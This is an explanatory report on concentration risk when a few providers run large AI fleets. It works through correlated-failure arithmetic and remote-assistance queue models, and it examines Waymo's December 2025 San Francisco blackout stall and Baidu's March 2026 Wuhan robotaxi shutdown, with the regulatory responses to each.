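# Concentration risk when a few providers operate the AI fleets a society runs on

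## What it means for AI fleets to fail together

Concentration risk is the risk that comes from depending heavily on one thing. Bankers use the term when too much of their lending goes to one borrower. AI systems raise the same problem when one company runs thousands of them, or when thousands of businesses build on one company's model. A *fleet* is a large number of vehicles, robots or software agents that run the same AI system under one operator. One example is the roughly 4,000 driverless taxis, or robotaxis, run by Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. Because these cars run the same software, they can all stop in the same minute, whereas 4,000 human taxi drivers would not all fall ill at once.

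The *operator* is the company that runs a fleet from day to day and can update or stop it, as the Chinese internet company Baidu does with its robotaxi service Apollo Go. A *provider* supplies the model, cloud computing or software on which others' services run; Amazon is a provider when it rents servers to a company whose chatbot runs on them. One company can fill both roles, or they can be split between companies. Pony.ai, a Chinese developer of self-driving cars, runs robotaxis itself, but it also has partners who buy cars and help to run them while Pony.ai licenses and supports the technology, according to TMTPost's report on its results for the third quarter of 2026, *小马智行三季报*. Pony.ai and the ride-hailing company Uber plan to put more than 2,000 robotaxis on European roads. Global Times' *Chinese driverless technology firm to deploy over 2,000 Robotaxis in Europe* (2026) lists three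 separate jobs in that plan: the driving technology, the ride-hailing platform and the daily running of the cars. A firm that charges and cleans the cars under such a plan may have no control over the software that drives them.

In a *common-cause failure*, many units fail at once from a single cause, such as a faulty map update that halts every car that loads it. *Correlation* is the degree to which one unit's failure makes another's more likely at the same time. For example, if two taxis use the same mobile phone mast and one has lost its connection, the other is more likely to have lost it too. The *failure domain* of a component is everything that stops working when that component fails. For the mast it is the cars within range, and for the computer that assigns trips it may be the whole fleet.

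When a self-driving car cannot continue its trip, it enters a *minimal risk condition*, which means it stops or parks. A car with a broken sensor, for example, pulls over to the kerb and waits. A car can often avoid this by requesting *remote assistance*, which is advice from a person in an operations centre.

### Three kinds of concentration

The simplest kind of concentration is one operator running many units, such as self-driving cars. The cars share everything the operator controls centrally, including software, maps, remote-assistance staff and the operating permit. If the operator loses that permit, all its cars must come off the road, however well each one drives.

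Many operators can also use one model, which is harder to notice because customers see several brands. *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026) reports that Baidu is testing its cars on public roads in London with both Uber and its rival Lyft. If both services open to the public, a passenger who gives up on one app and tries the other could end up waiting for the same driving system. Similarly, a bank and its insurer may buy software agents from two firms that both send every request to one company's model.

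Finally, rival providers can share a data centre or network. Two AI companies may have trained different models, with different staff, and still rent machines in the same building. If the power fails there, both go down, so a customer who bought from both as a precaution is not protected.

A regulator who only counts operators will notice when fleets share an operator but miss the other ways they can fail together. Splitting a service among several operators helps only to the extent that they use different models and data centers. Even then, the fleets may fail together, because models from different companies can make the same mistakes.

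### The arithmetic

Suppose a fleet has N cars, and each stops with probability p in any given hour. The expected number of stopped cars is Np whether or not the stops are correlated, but correlation changes the spread around that average.

Write 1 for a car that stops during the hour and 0 for a car that does not. Each car's number has variance p(1 − p), so the N cars contribute Np(1 − p). The variance of a sum also includes the covariance of each ordered pair of cars. There are N(N − 1) such pairs, and if every two cars have correlation r, each pair contributes rp(1 − p). Adding the two parts gives the variance of the number of stopped cars:

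Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r]

If N = 1,000 and p = 0.001, the expected number of stopped cars is one. If the cars are independent, r is 0, the variance is 0.999, and the standard deviation (the square root of the variance, a measure of how far the count in a typical hour is from the average) is about 1. If r is 0.1, the bracket becomes 1 + 99.9, or 100.9, so the variance is about 100.8 and the standard deviation about 10. A correlation of 0.1 would have little effect in a small fleet, but it has a large effect here because each car can stop at the same time as any of 999 others.

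The standard deviation does not determine how bad the worst hours are, because very different patterns of failure can have the same p and r, as these four versions of the 1,000-car fleet show. Each averages one stopped car an hour.

| Pattern of failure | r | Standard deviation | A bad hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every car fails independently | 0 | 1 | Ten or more cars stop, about once in a thousand years |
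| A shared fault stops about a tenth of the fleet | 0.1 | 10 | About 100 cars stop, once in 100 hours |
| A shared fault stops the whole fleet, and cars also fail singly | 0.1 | 10 | All 1,000 stop, once in 10,000 hours (14 months) |
| Cars only ever fail all together | 1 | 32 | All 1,000 stop, once in 1,000 hours (six weeks) |

The second and third fleets have the same average and the same correlation. A city might tolerate a hundred stranded cars every four days or so but be completely unprepared for a thousand once a year. An operator with a year of good records could have a fleet like the one in either the first row or the third, since a fault that occurs once every 14 months on average has a fair chance of not occurring in a given 12. A fleet's ordinary record consists mostly of single breakdowns, so it holds little information about common-cause failures.

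### Why the same average can do more harm

Other drivers can steer around a single stopped car, but many cars stopped at once block the roads, including those that recovery trucks need. Passengers all look for other transport at the same time, so buses fill up and taxis run out. Repair crews with the capacity to clear one car an hour are overwhelmed when a thousand need clearing at once. Stopping is the cautious choice for any one car, but FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) counts the resulting collective standstill as a harm to public order in its own right.

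Remote assistance is a shared backup that could run out quickly if many cars needed it at once. Waymo's cars in California made 161,824 stops for remote assistance in the third quarter of 2026, or about 1,760 a day and 73 an hour, according to Hubbard's (2026) analysis of filings with the state's utilities commission, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. If a thousand cars all needed help within a few minutes, the operations centre would face more than half a normal day's work at once. A centre staffed for the average load would have far too few people, but hiring enough for such a peak would leave most of them idle nearly all the time.

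Suppose harm grows with the square of the number of stopped cars, so that ten cars do a hundred times the harm of one. The expected value of the square is the variance plus the square of the average. For the 1,000-car fleet, that is about 2 if r is 0 and about 102 if r is 0.1. The cars break down exactly as often in both cases, but the expected harm is about fifty times greater in the second. The square is only a guess at how harm grows, but expected harm would still be higher in the second case as long as harm grows faster than the number of stopped cars.

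Some harms do not grow like that. If a software fault makes cars hit cyclists, it matters little to the victims whether the collisions all happen on one day or over a year, unless there are enough at once to fill the hospitals. For harms of this sort, the average amount of harm matters much more than whether the failures are correlated. Arguments about concentration often depend on which sort of harm the speaker has in mind.

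### How concentrated the fleets are at the end of 2026

Waymo had 4,000 vehicles on October 19, 2026, and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026). It also reportedly wanted 8,000 by the end of 2026 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*), which would mean doubling the fleet in ten weeks. *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026) puts the fleet at 4,000 to 4,500 vehicles in 15 American metropolitan areas.

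The number of Waymo cars on a city's own streets matters more to that city than the national total, but Waymo does not publish figures by city. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) reproduces Bloomberg estimates from around the start of September: more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, more than 900 in Los Angeles and more than 500 in Phoenix. Austin had over 300 and Atlanta over 200, and passengers in both cities book them through Uber. Houston and Orlando had just over 50 each. Roughly a third of the fleet was therefore in the San Francisco area, and a fault confined to that area would have stopped about as many cars as a fault everywhere except San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix.

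Correlation matters more as a fleet grows. In a fleet of 20,000 cars with the same p as before, an average of 20 cars stop each hour. If the cars are independent, the standard deviation is about 4.5, which is a smaller share of the fleet than with 1,000 cars. If r is 0.1, the standard deviation is about 200, or one percent of the fleet, the same share as with 1,000 cars, so adding cars no longer makes the fleet steadier relative to its size.

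Apollo Go's size is harder to estimate. 杨 reports that it had reached 30 cities worldwide by October 2026 and that its cars had driven more than 390 million kilometres in total by the end of that month. The 30 cities are not comparable with Waymo's 15 areas because some of them host only tests, as Huxiu's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026) points out. The article also criticises Baidu for not disclosing how many cars it runs in Shenzhen, the city whose growth Baidu advertised most. FintecDaily gives only a lower bound for the whole fleet, which is more than 1,000 vehicles at some point in 2026.

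Distances driven give a rough check on the size of Apollo Go's fleet. Its cars covered about 34 million kilometres in the third quarter. Waymo's California cars covered 33.3 million miles, or about 54 million kilometres, in the same period, with a fleet that Bloomberg estimated at just over 2,100 vehicles. At the same distance per car, Apollo Go would need about 1,300 cars. It probably has more, since part of its service was not running normally that summer. Pony.ai discloses more about its fleet, which had 2,768 robotaxis on September 30, up from 1,975 three months earlier, according to TMTPost.

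Three American companies held 61 percent of the world cloud market in the third quarter of 2026, according to Synergy Research Group figures reported by Haranas (2026) in *Cloud Market Share Q3*. Amazon had 26 percent, Microsoft 19 and Google 16. The three had 62 percent a year earlier, and their combined share barely changed because Google's gain came almost entirely from Amazon's share. The market grew by 55 percent over that year, to $168 billion for the quarter, so much more now depends on the same three companies.

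The leading AI companies have begun to appear in the same ranking as sellers of computing, which measures shares of business spending on cloud infrastructure. SpaceX, which bought the AI company xAI earlier in 2026, had 3 percent, Anthropic 2 percent and OpenAI around 1 percent. These shares don't show how many people or software agents depend on each company's models, because a model can be indispensable to many services and still account for a small part of the world's cloud spending.

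### The case for one large operator

There is a serious argument that concentration makes fleets safer. When a human driver misjudges a flooded underpass, no other driver in the city learns from it. A fleet operator can study the same mistake once and correct every car within days. An operator with more cars encounters each rare situation sooner and can spend more on investigating it. Ten small operators would each have to make the mistake themselves, unless they shared their data.

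Waymo's recent record in California fits this argument. It reported 201 collisions in the third quarter of 2026, down from 291 in the second, although its cars drove 18 percent more miles. These counts include any contact, however minor. Hubbard puts the rate at 6.0 collisions per million miles, down from about ten the quarter before and the lowest in the seven quarters for which the state has published comparable figures. The cars drove nearly half of those miles without a passenger, which might make the rate look better than it is, but collisions per ride also fell by about 29 percent. Pony.ai's insurers seem to see a similar trend, since the cost of renewing cover on its newest cars fell by 19 percent in a year.

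Small new operators can perform badly. The Chinese transport company Hello began a robotaxi trial in the city of Zhuzhou in August 2025. According to FintecDaily, one of its cars failed to stop immediately after a collision in November, another trapped pedestrians underneath it in December, and the trial was halted. One trial is weak evidence about small operators in general, and the California figures compare Waymo with its own past rather than with smaller rivals. Still, experience probably makes some difference.

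However, learning from experience has limits. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes cars that keep meeting situations they have no script for as the service spreads to new cities. Operators learn fastest from frequent problems, but a fault that stops the whole fleet may happen only once. The update system that lets an operator correct every car within days will also spread any mistake in an update across the fleet.

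A large operator may well have a lower p and a higher r. Suppose its experience halves p in the 1,000-car example, to 0.0005, while r stays at 0.1. The expected number of stopped cars falls from one to a half, but the standard deviation falls only from 10 to about 7. If the harm is injuries, which add up, halving p is a large gain and makes the operator the better choice. If the harm grows with the square of the number of stopped cars, the operator would have to cut p to about a fiftieth of its original value to do as well as a fleet of independent cars.

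## The San Francisco blackout of December 2025

On Saturday, December 20, 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco. According to Fortune, that was nearly a third of the utility PG&E's customers in the city. Traffic lights went dark across whole districts, and Waymo's robotaxis began to stop at junctions and in traffic lanes, some with their hazard lights blinking. Most of the cars seem to have been working properly. They were waiting for Waymo's remote-assistance staff, who fell behind because so many cars sent queries at once.

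### From dark signals to a suspended service

Drivers treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where everyone halts and then takes turns to cross. Waymo programs its cars to do the same, but a car may first ask remote assistance to confirm that it can safely cross, and it then stays where it is until someone replies. Waymo (2026) explained this in written answers to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses paid passenger services. The company adopted the confirmation rule as a precaution in its early days on the road, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a blog post published three days after the outage. The rule had worked in smaller power cuts.

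Waymo detected the first dark signals at about noon. At around 3 p.m. it began calling some cars back to their depots because its own buildings were losing power. For the first few hours, the cars on the road had little trouble with the dark junctions. At about 5 p.m. requests rose far above their usual level, answers slowed, and some cars sat at junctions waiting for them. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and told its cars to park or return to a depot. It resumed service on Sunday afternoon, except in the areas that still had no power.

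The most detailed account of the effects on the city is *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency filed with the commission on February 13 for itself and the fire, police and emergency departments. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times. The calls totaled two hours and 36 minutes, most of it on hold, and one dispatcher stayed on the line for 53 minutes. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo directly.

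Fire department records show three cases in which a Waymo car got in the way of an emergency crew. The first crew to reach the burning substation, at 2:20 p.m., found a Waymo blocking traffic, and firefighters had to move it to make room for more engines. An ambulance that set out at 5:14 p.m. encountered a disabled Waymo and arrived 40 minutes late. Staff called the hotline at 5:28 and again at 5:55 to ask when help would come. Near Grant Avenue, a Waymo blocked a fire engine on its way to another fire, and a dispatcher who called at 5:43 was still on hold ten minutes later. The backlog could explain the last two cases, but the car at the substation blocked traffic more than two hours before the surge in requests.

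The city counted 42 separate reports of trouble with self-driving cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the Saturday before. Seven of the 42 described Waymo cars blocking public transport, and one transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. The reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service. Suspending service stops new trips, but a car already stuck at a junction stays there until someone answers its request for help or comes to move it.

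The blackout also increased the city's need for clear roads and free telephone lines. Emergency operators took 3,978 calls that day, compared with an average of 2,785, and the fire department's calls rose by 58 percent. Most of these calls had nothing to do with robotaxis. The 53 minutes a dispatcher spent on hold with Waymo were more disruptive than they would have been on a quiet Saturday, because the dispatcher had many more calls to answer.

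### What the counts measure

Waymo told the commission that 829 of its cars drove in the outage area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. They logged 1,593 "stoppage events", an average of nearly two per car. The commission defines these as stops of two minutes or more in which a car cannot proceed without outside help. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and SFCTA, the county's transport authority, both report more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but the figure counts stops, not cars.

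In more than 96 percent of the stops, the car resumed driving by itself. From the remainder, the city estimated that people had to retrieve as many as 64 cars, and Waymo later told KQED the number was 62. Waymo knew of two cars that first responders had moved, but SFMTA found at least four such incidents and believed there were more, because crews in an emergency have more urgent work than filing reports.

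Waymo argues that the figure of 1,593 stops overstates its effect on traffic. The figure includes cars held up by congestion or by other people's driving, and the company says it cannot always tell whether a car needed the help it received. But the figure does not show how long the stops lasted. Each lasted at least two minutes, so together they lasted more than 53 hours. A three-minute stop at the kerb and a 40-minute stop in front of an ambulance each count once. The city asked for the times and places of the stops so that it could tell minor ones from serious ones, but Waymo had reported those details to the state in confidence.

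At a hearing on January 9, Waymo's lawyer called the total number of stops a trade secret, according to CPUC's *Reporter's Transcript* (2026). When the judge asked whether the number alone was confidential, the lawyer said it was, because anyone could combine it with public information to work out how Waymo uses its fleet. Three weeks later Waymo published the number voluntarily but reserved the right to withhold such figures in future.

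### How the queue grows

Suppose requests for help arrive at a rate of *a* per minute and *c* people are on duty, each able to handle *m* requests per minute, so that together they can handle *cm*. While *a* is comfortably below *cm*, cars wait only briefly. Once *a* exceeds *cm*, the backlog grows by *a* − *cm* requests every minute.

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. *Advice, not control* (Waymo, 2026) describes 70 as the number on duty, although KQED reports it as the number employed. The total workforce must be several times larger, since the service runs day and night. Fewer than 70 may have been available to answer questions about dark signals. The figure includes a team that deals with collisions and the police, and Waymo matches each request with an agent certified to handle it, according to its letter to Senator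 Edward Markey (2026).

The rates are harder to find. All seven companies that the senator questioned refused to disclose how often their agents step in, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. The example below therefore uses the reported 70 agents and 3,000 cars, as if they also applied in December, and assumes everything else:

- Each answer takes an agent one minute, so m is 1 and the 70 agents can answer 70 requests per minute.
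- On an ordinary day each of the 3,000 cars sends one request an hour, or 50 per minute for the whole fleet.
- During the blackout 400 cars are driving in the outage area at once, and each sends an extra request every ten minutes, which adds 40 per minute.
- Agents deal with the ordinary requests first.

The one-minute assumption is pessimistic, because Waymo's letter gives the average time to an answer as "a matter of seconds", but it is optimistic to assume that all 70 agents can answer every kind of request. The 40 extra requests per minute would come to 2,200 between 5 and 5:55 p.m., which is at least compatible with the roughly 7,000 dark signals that Waymo's cars crossed that day.

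With these numbers, a is 90 and cm is 70, so the backlog initially grows by 20 requests per minute. At that pace, 1,100 cars would be waiting by 5:55 p.m., nearly three times as many as the example has in the area. The simple formula overshoots because a car waiting at one junction can't reach the next and send another request, so a falls as the queue grows.

The agents can spare 20 answers per minute for the outage area. The queue stops growing when only 200 cars there are still moving, because together they send 20 requests per minute. The other 200, half the cars in the area, are then stuck for about ten minutes each, even though every agent is working without a break. The queue comes close to this size within half an hour.

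| Change to the example | Requests per minute at first | Answers per minute | Cars waiting once the queue settles | Wait for an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 70 | 200 | 10 minutes |
| Each answer takes 75 seconds | 90 | 56 | 340 | 57 minutes |
| Waymo has 30 more agents on duty | 90 | 100 | Few | Short |
| Cars ask a fifth as often at dark signals | 58 | 70 | Few | Short |
| 250 of the 400 cars park before the surge | 65 | 70 | Few | Short |

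In the second row, agents take just 15 seconds longer to judge crowded junctions, but the wait rises from ten minutes to nearly an hour because ordinary requests already take up 50 of the 56 answers the agents can give each minute. If an answer took 30 seconds, the same 70 agents could handle 140 requests per minute and no queue would form. Since a queue did form on December 20, requests must have been slower to answer or more frequent than that, or fewer agents must have been free to take them.

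The agents also form a single pool for the whole fleet, and each returns to it after answering a request. If they took requests in order of arrival, instead of handling the ordinary ones first, a power cut in San Francisco would make cars in Phoenix and Los Angeles, which still had power, wait as long as those in San Francisco. There is no report that this happened in December, but a larger blackout could cause such delays unless Waymo sets some agents aside for other cities.

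### Fewer questions or an earlier stop

Waymo has mainly tried to reduce the number of requests its cars send to remote assistance. It can now tell its cars which areas have a blackout. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, quotes Chinmay Jain, Waymo's director of product management, as saying that cars at dark traffic lights in such an area "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance". The company has also set up an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights, so that staff can react sooner.

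If the example is roughly right, this is a better remedy than hiring agents who would mostly sit idle. It also keeps working if a power cut takes down the mobile network, when agents couldn't help, however many there were. A network failure is closer to what happened in Wuhan three months later, when robotaxis lost their link to the cloud.

The update has a drawback, though. Waymo's cars used to request confirmation because they could not always determine whether it was safe to cross, and some of them will now cross without it. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on December 20, which is good evidence that they can usually manage. But they could still request help that day, so the crossings do not show how well they would have done without it. The update also relies on Waymo to notice an outage and mark the right area. If Waymo marks the area late, the cars will send the same requests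 as before.

In its letter to the senator, Waymo also reports that its cars had 90 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers had in the same areas, over its first 127 million driverless miles. At a hearing on March 2, 2026, the company told city supervisors that the reduction for San Francisco alone was 88 percent. These reductions are large, and they matter more than a few hours of blocked junctions in judging whether the city is better off with the cars. But crash figures are a poor measure of harm during a blackout, because a car that holds up an ambulance may do serious harm without being in a crash.

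Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune that the cars' software did not seem to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure", because Waymo could not cope with so many cars needing help at once, and thought it should have suspended service as soon as the cars began to have trouble. The timeline gives this some support, since the surge began at about 5 p.m. and the ambulance was delayed and the engine blocked near Grant Avenue in the 55 minutes before the suspension.

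Suspending service early is less disruptive than suspending it late. A car that parks at 4:30 p.m. can choose a space by the kerb, but one that gets the order at 5:55 may be in the middle of a queue, or may have to cross several junctions without working traffic lights on its way to the depot and request help at each. But an operator that suspends service at every sign of trouble will often do so unnecessarily, and leave passengers without a ride during a power cut that has also closed train stations. The new alert should help Waymo decide when to suspend service, but someone still has to set the limit on help requests.

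Koopman also asked what would have happened in an earthquake, which could leave thousands of robotaxis blocking the roads. At the January hearing, Mark Gruberg of the San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance called the blackout a possible "dress rehearsal" and doubted that any company could keep enough remote staff for such a day. Taxi drivers compete with Waymo for passengers, but the queue example supports his doubt. An earthquake would probably raise *a* by far more than a blackout does, and cars would need help with rubble and broken roads, which an instruction about dark signals doesn't cover.

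### Which car to help first

Delays depend on the order in which agents answer requests as well as on how many they answer. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith suspects that operators of self-driving cars lack good systems for sorting, queuing and reassigning requests when there are more than agents can answer. A poor system could cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone. Smith offered this overload as speculation, along with two other possible causes: the wireless network failed, or cars rejected the agents' advice. Waymo has since reported a backlog, which makes overload the most likely of the three.

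Smith was also struck by pictures of robotaxis blocking one another. A resident of the Mission District told Fortune about five Waymos crowding the junction outside his home. If the front car is waiting for an answer, it does no good to answer the four behind it first. An agent who sees only one car's request at a time can't know that the others are stuck behind it. To clear the junction quickly, Waymo's system would have to treat the five cars as one problem and answer the front car first. It would also need to identify cars stopped in front of a fire station or on an ambulance's route. Waymo told the supervisors in March that it had created a kind of triage for operational problems, according to SFCTA, but it declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic or when it would have more capacity.

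A car also needs something sensible to do while it waits for an answer. Waymo explained in its letter that a car looks for a safe place to pull over if it cannot keep a stable connection with its agents. On December 20 the connection seems to have held, but the answers were late and cars stood still at junctions. Aurora, which develops self-driving trucks, told the same senator that its trucks make a safe manoeuvre, such as leaving the freeway, if nobody responds to a request for any reason. City streets have fewer places to pull over than freeways, but a car could still treat a long wait for an answer like a lost connection.

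Smith would like the industry's standard for automated driving to set minimum requirements for a minimal risk condition. Without them, a car that halts in a live traffic lane might qualify just because it has stopped. Under the standard, a level 4 system must be able to reach a minimal risk condition without a person's help, while a level 3 system may depend on a person to take over. Smith says a car arguably belongs in level 3 if it pauses in traffic where a human driver would not and waits for someone to advise it.

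### What regulators did

In 2024, California passed AB 1777, which requires operators of self-driving cars to provide, by July 1, 2026, a hotline on which first responders can reach a person within 30 seconds. The 53-minute call in December lasted more than a hundred times that limit, and the average call lasted about five minutes. Waymo told the supervisors in March that it had trained its hotline staff further, but it could not say how many people it had added for surges.

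It is unclear whether operators have met the limit since July. A good average response time would not show that they had, because hotline calls bunch together, as requests from cars do. A company could answer within 30 seconds on 364 days of the year and still leave dispatchers on hold during the next blackout. The hotline had already failed once, on June 8, 2025, when dispatchers needed five calls and 38 minutes, and Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message.

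Lawmakers and regulators have since responded to the problem of robotaxis blocking roads. California will penalise companies whose cars block first responders for more than 30 minutes (Moon, 2026, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*). A federal bill that Congressman Kevin Mullin introduced in July 2026 would set standard procedures for robotaxis that encounter emergency crews (Maxwell, 2026, *San Mateo Congressman Introduces Federal Bill Regulating Robotaxis During Emergencies*). A penalty for each blockage gives operators a reason to clear their cars quickly, but it comes after the harm, and the city wanted operators to prepare beforehand.

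It made that case to the utilities commission, which had opened a proceeding on rules for self-driving passenger services in August 2025. SFMTA asked the commission to require emergency plans from each operator, to make operators consult local agencies and rehearse the plans with them, and to give cities data on the number, length and location of stops. Waymo told the commission, in reply to its questions, that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue that the proceeding should address, because the company had already identified the improvements it needed.

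The commission has not yet taken up the city's request. CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), which Commissioner Matthew Baker proposed on September 4, covers exemptions from vehicle rules, the return of suspended permits, disclosure of where cars may drive, airports, and vehicles built without controls for a human driver. It has no section on disaster planning. The commission could vote on it as early as October 8, and the proposal would keep the proceeding open, with rules on children travelling alone to follow. In August, the commission approved a larger Waymo service in the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles and new ones in Sacramento and San Diego (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California*). The state's Department of Motor Vehicles has been stricter. It barred Waymo from freeways in November over other incidents (Kelety, 2026, *California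 bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*).

Critics at the January hearing wanted more than emergency plans. The union that represents ride-hailing drivers asked the commission to suspend permits after dangerous encounters with emergency crews. One driver told Axios that California should cap self-driving cars at 5 percent of all ride-hailing vehicles (*Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*). The driver presumably favours the cap because it would protect drivers' jobs, but it would also limit how many self-driving cars could stop at once.

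San Francisco made a milder request, that the duties "scale proportionally with fleet size", because the risk to the city grows with the number of vehicles. The queue example suggests that proportional duties might not be enough. If Waymo doubles both its fleet and its agents, each car in a blackout waits as long as before, but 400 cars are stopped in the same streets instead of 200. To keep that number from rising, the company would have to add agents faster than cars, or make each car less likely to request help. Bloomberg's estimate of more than 1,200 Waymos in San Francisco by September 2026 is already well above the 829 that drove in the outage area. Storms and crowds have also stopped Waymo's cars since the blackout, so the company needs to plan for more than power cuts.

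## The Wuhan robotaxi shutdown of March 2026

On the evening of March 31, 2026, about a hundred of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stalled on the roads of Wuhan, in central China. They had probably lost contact with Baidu's computers altogether, unlike Waymo's cars in San Francisco, which had stood waiting for overloaded staff to answer them. Baidu has still not explained the fault. Chinese regulators reportedly responded by halting new robotaxi permits for every company in the country.

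### The evening of March 31

Wuhan's traffic police began receiving reports of stopped robotaxis at 8:57 p.m., according to Spooky (2026), in *Over 100 Self-Driving Robotaxis Stop Working Simultaneously*. A traffic officer counted at least 100 cars, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). The Chinese news site ifeng puts the number at about 80 to 100 in *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) and reports that the cars stopped on main roads, including the city's Second and Third Ring Roads.

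The share of the fleet that stopped is unclear because Baidu does not publish the fleet's size. *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by The Star, refers to "hundreds" of robotaxis that later came off Wuhan's streets. A hundred stopped cars would be a quarter of a fleet of 400 but a tenth of a fleet of 1,000. The rest may have kept driving, been parked, or stopped in places where nobody called the police.

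One passenger, Lu Guanggu, was on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road when his car stopped. Wang Zhen (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, reports that a trip that should have taken about 20 minutes took Lu nearly two hours. The app still showed the trip as active, and nobody answered his calls to customer service. After about half an hour, an automated voice in the car blamed a "network issue". The doors opened, but traffic was passing so close that he stayed inside.

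Other passengers had different results with the emergency button. One pressed it several times, but the system cut off each call, and he had to ring customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered, according to ifeng's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). Another, whose account FintecDaily reproduces, saw an on-screen message saying staff would arrive in five minutes. When nobody had come after ten, he pressed the button and within seconds reached a person who offered a refund and let him leave. He opened the door and walked away. A few calls got through while many did not, which looks more like an overloaded line than a broken one.

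Police reported no injuries. However, ifeng describes several rear-end collisions in which drivers could not avoid the stationary cars, and some videos posted online show cars hit from behind.

### What failed

The police called the cause a "system failure" and said they were still investigating. The phrase could cover a fault in the cars, in Baidu's servers or in the network between them. ifeng reports, without giving a source, that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, the remote servers that support the fleet, and that this triggered an automatic "minimal risk strategy" that made them stop where they were.

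Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, similarly told Wang Zhen that a simultaneous stop was more likely to come from a break in communication with the servers than from a failure of the driving software. His inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because the cars also share software and maps. In August 2024, a map fault led Apollo Go to suspend service in Wuhan, according to FintecDaily.

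Baidu has told individual passengers more than it has told the public. The automated message in Lu's car and the person who answered the emergency call both gave the network as the cause. The mobile phone network as a whole was probably working, since at least one emergency call connected in seconds. The fault was therefore most likely in Baidu's own servers or their link to the outside, unless the emergency button uses a separate connection.

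On April 2, Wuhan's transport bureau said it had begun investigating the root cause and would publish its findings. It appears not to have done so by late November. FintecDaily reported in September that Baidu had not disclosed the cause or the changes it had made, and a November 27 Huxiu article about preparations to restart the service mentioned no official finding. Without published findings, other operators cannot check whether their own fleets have the same weakness.

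Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, has continued to promote the service's safety. Gasgoo's *Robin Li states at APEC that Apollo Go's safety record* (2026) reports him saying that its record is about ten times as good as that of human drivers. If the comparison counts crashes or injuries, as such comparisons usually do, a night when a hundred cars stopped and nobody was hurt would barely affect it.

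### Stop, pull over or drive on

A car can detect a lost connection by checking for a regular message from the operator's servers. If no message arrives within a set period, the car treats the connection as lost. If the period is too short, a car might stop in every tunnel, but a long period leaves it driving for longer without anyone able to help. All the cars in a fleet may well use the same period, so when the servers fail, they all treat the connection as lost at almost the same time.

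Stopping in the lane requires the least from the car, only working brakes and enough computing to apply them. It may therefore be the only safe choice when the car's sensors or main computer have also failed, but it leaves the car stationary in moving traffic.

To pull over, a car must still be able to detect the road, predict how other vehicles will move and change lanes. It also needs somewhere to stop. If an elevated road has no usable shoulder, the car has to drive to the next exit. Zhu said that the cars in Wuhan should ideally have pulled over to the roadside. Lu's car left the main carriageway only after the emergency system responded, so it seems that his car, at least, was physically able to move out of the way much earlier.

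A car that loses its connection could also finish its trip using its own computer. Remote assistants only give advice, so the car can still steer and brake without them, but it cannot get help with confusing roadworks. It would need a recent enough map on board and a way to stop safely in a situation it could not handle. While the car was offline, the operator could not alert it to a closed road or see that a passenger was ill.

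These options can work in sequence. A car might drive on for a short distance, pull over at the first suitable place, and stop in its lane only if it cannot do either. Waymo's cars already look for a safe place to pull over if they cannot keep a stable connection. The sequence requires the car to distinguish a lost connection from a fault in its own driving system, because a car with bad sensors should not keep driving to find a place to pull over.

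According to a summary by the Korean newspaper ETNews, *우한 로보택시 집단 정지 사태* (2026), the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr and other local media argue that a stop that is safe for one car can endanger a city's traffic when dozens of cars stop at once. One reason is that each car then stays in the road for longer.

Suppose an operator has ten recovery crews, and each needs 20 minutes to reach a car and clear it. A single stranded car blocks its lane for 20 minutes. If 100 cars stop together, each crew has ten to clear, so the last cars wait 200 minutes and the average wait is 110. The cars block lanes for a total of about 183 hours, 550 times as long as one car would. The true figure would probably be higher, because the crews would have to drive through the traffic jams the cars caused.

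Every minute a stopped car spends in a live lane is another chance for someone to hit it, so the number of rear-end collisions should rise in roughly the same way. If 90 of the 100 cars could pull over by themselves, the remaining ten would each wait 20 minutes. The lanes would then be blocked for a little over three hours in total, about 98 percent less. An operator that tests one car at a time could easily miss this benefit, since it would see only a 20-minute delay.

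### A freeze for Baidu's competitors

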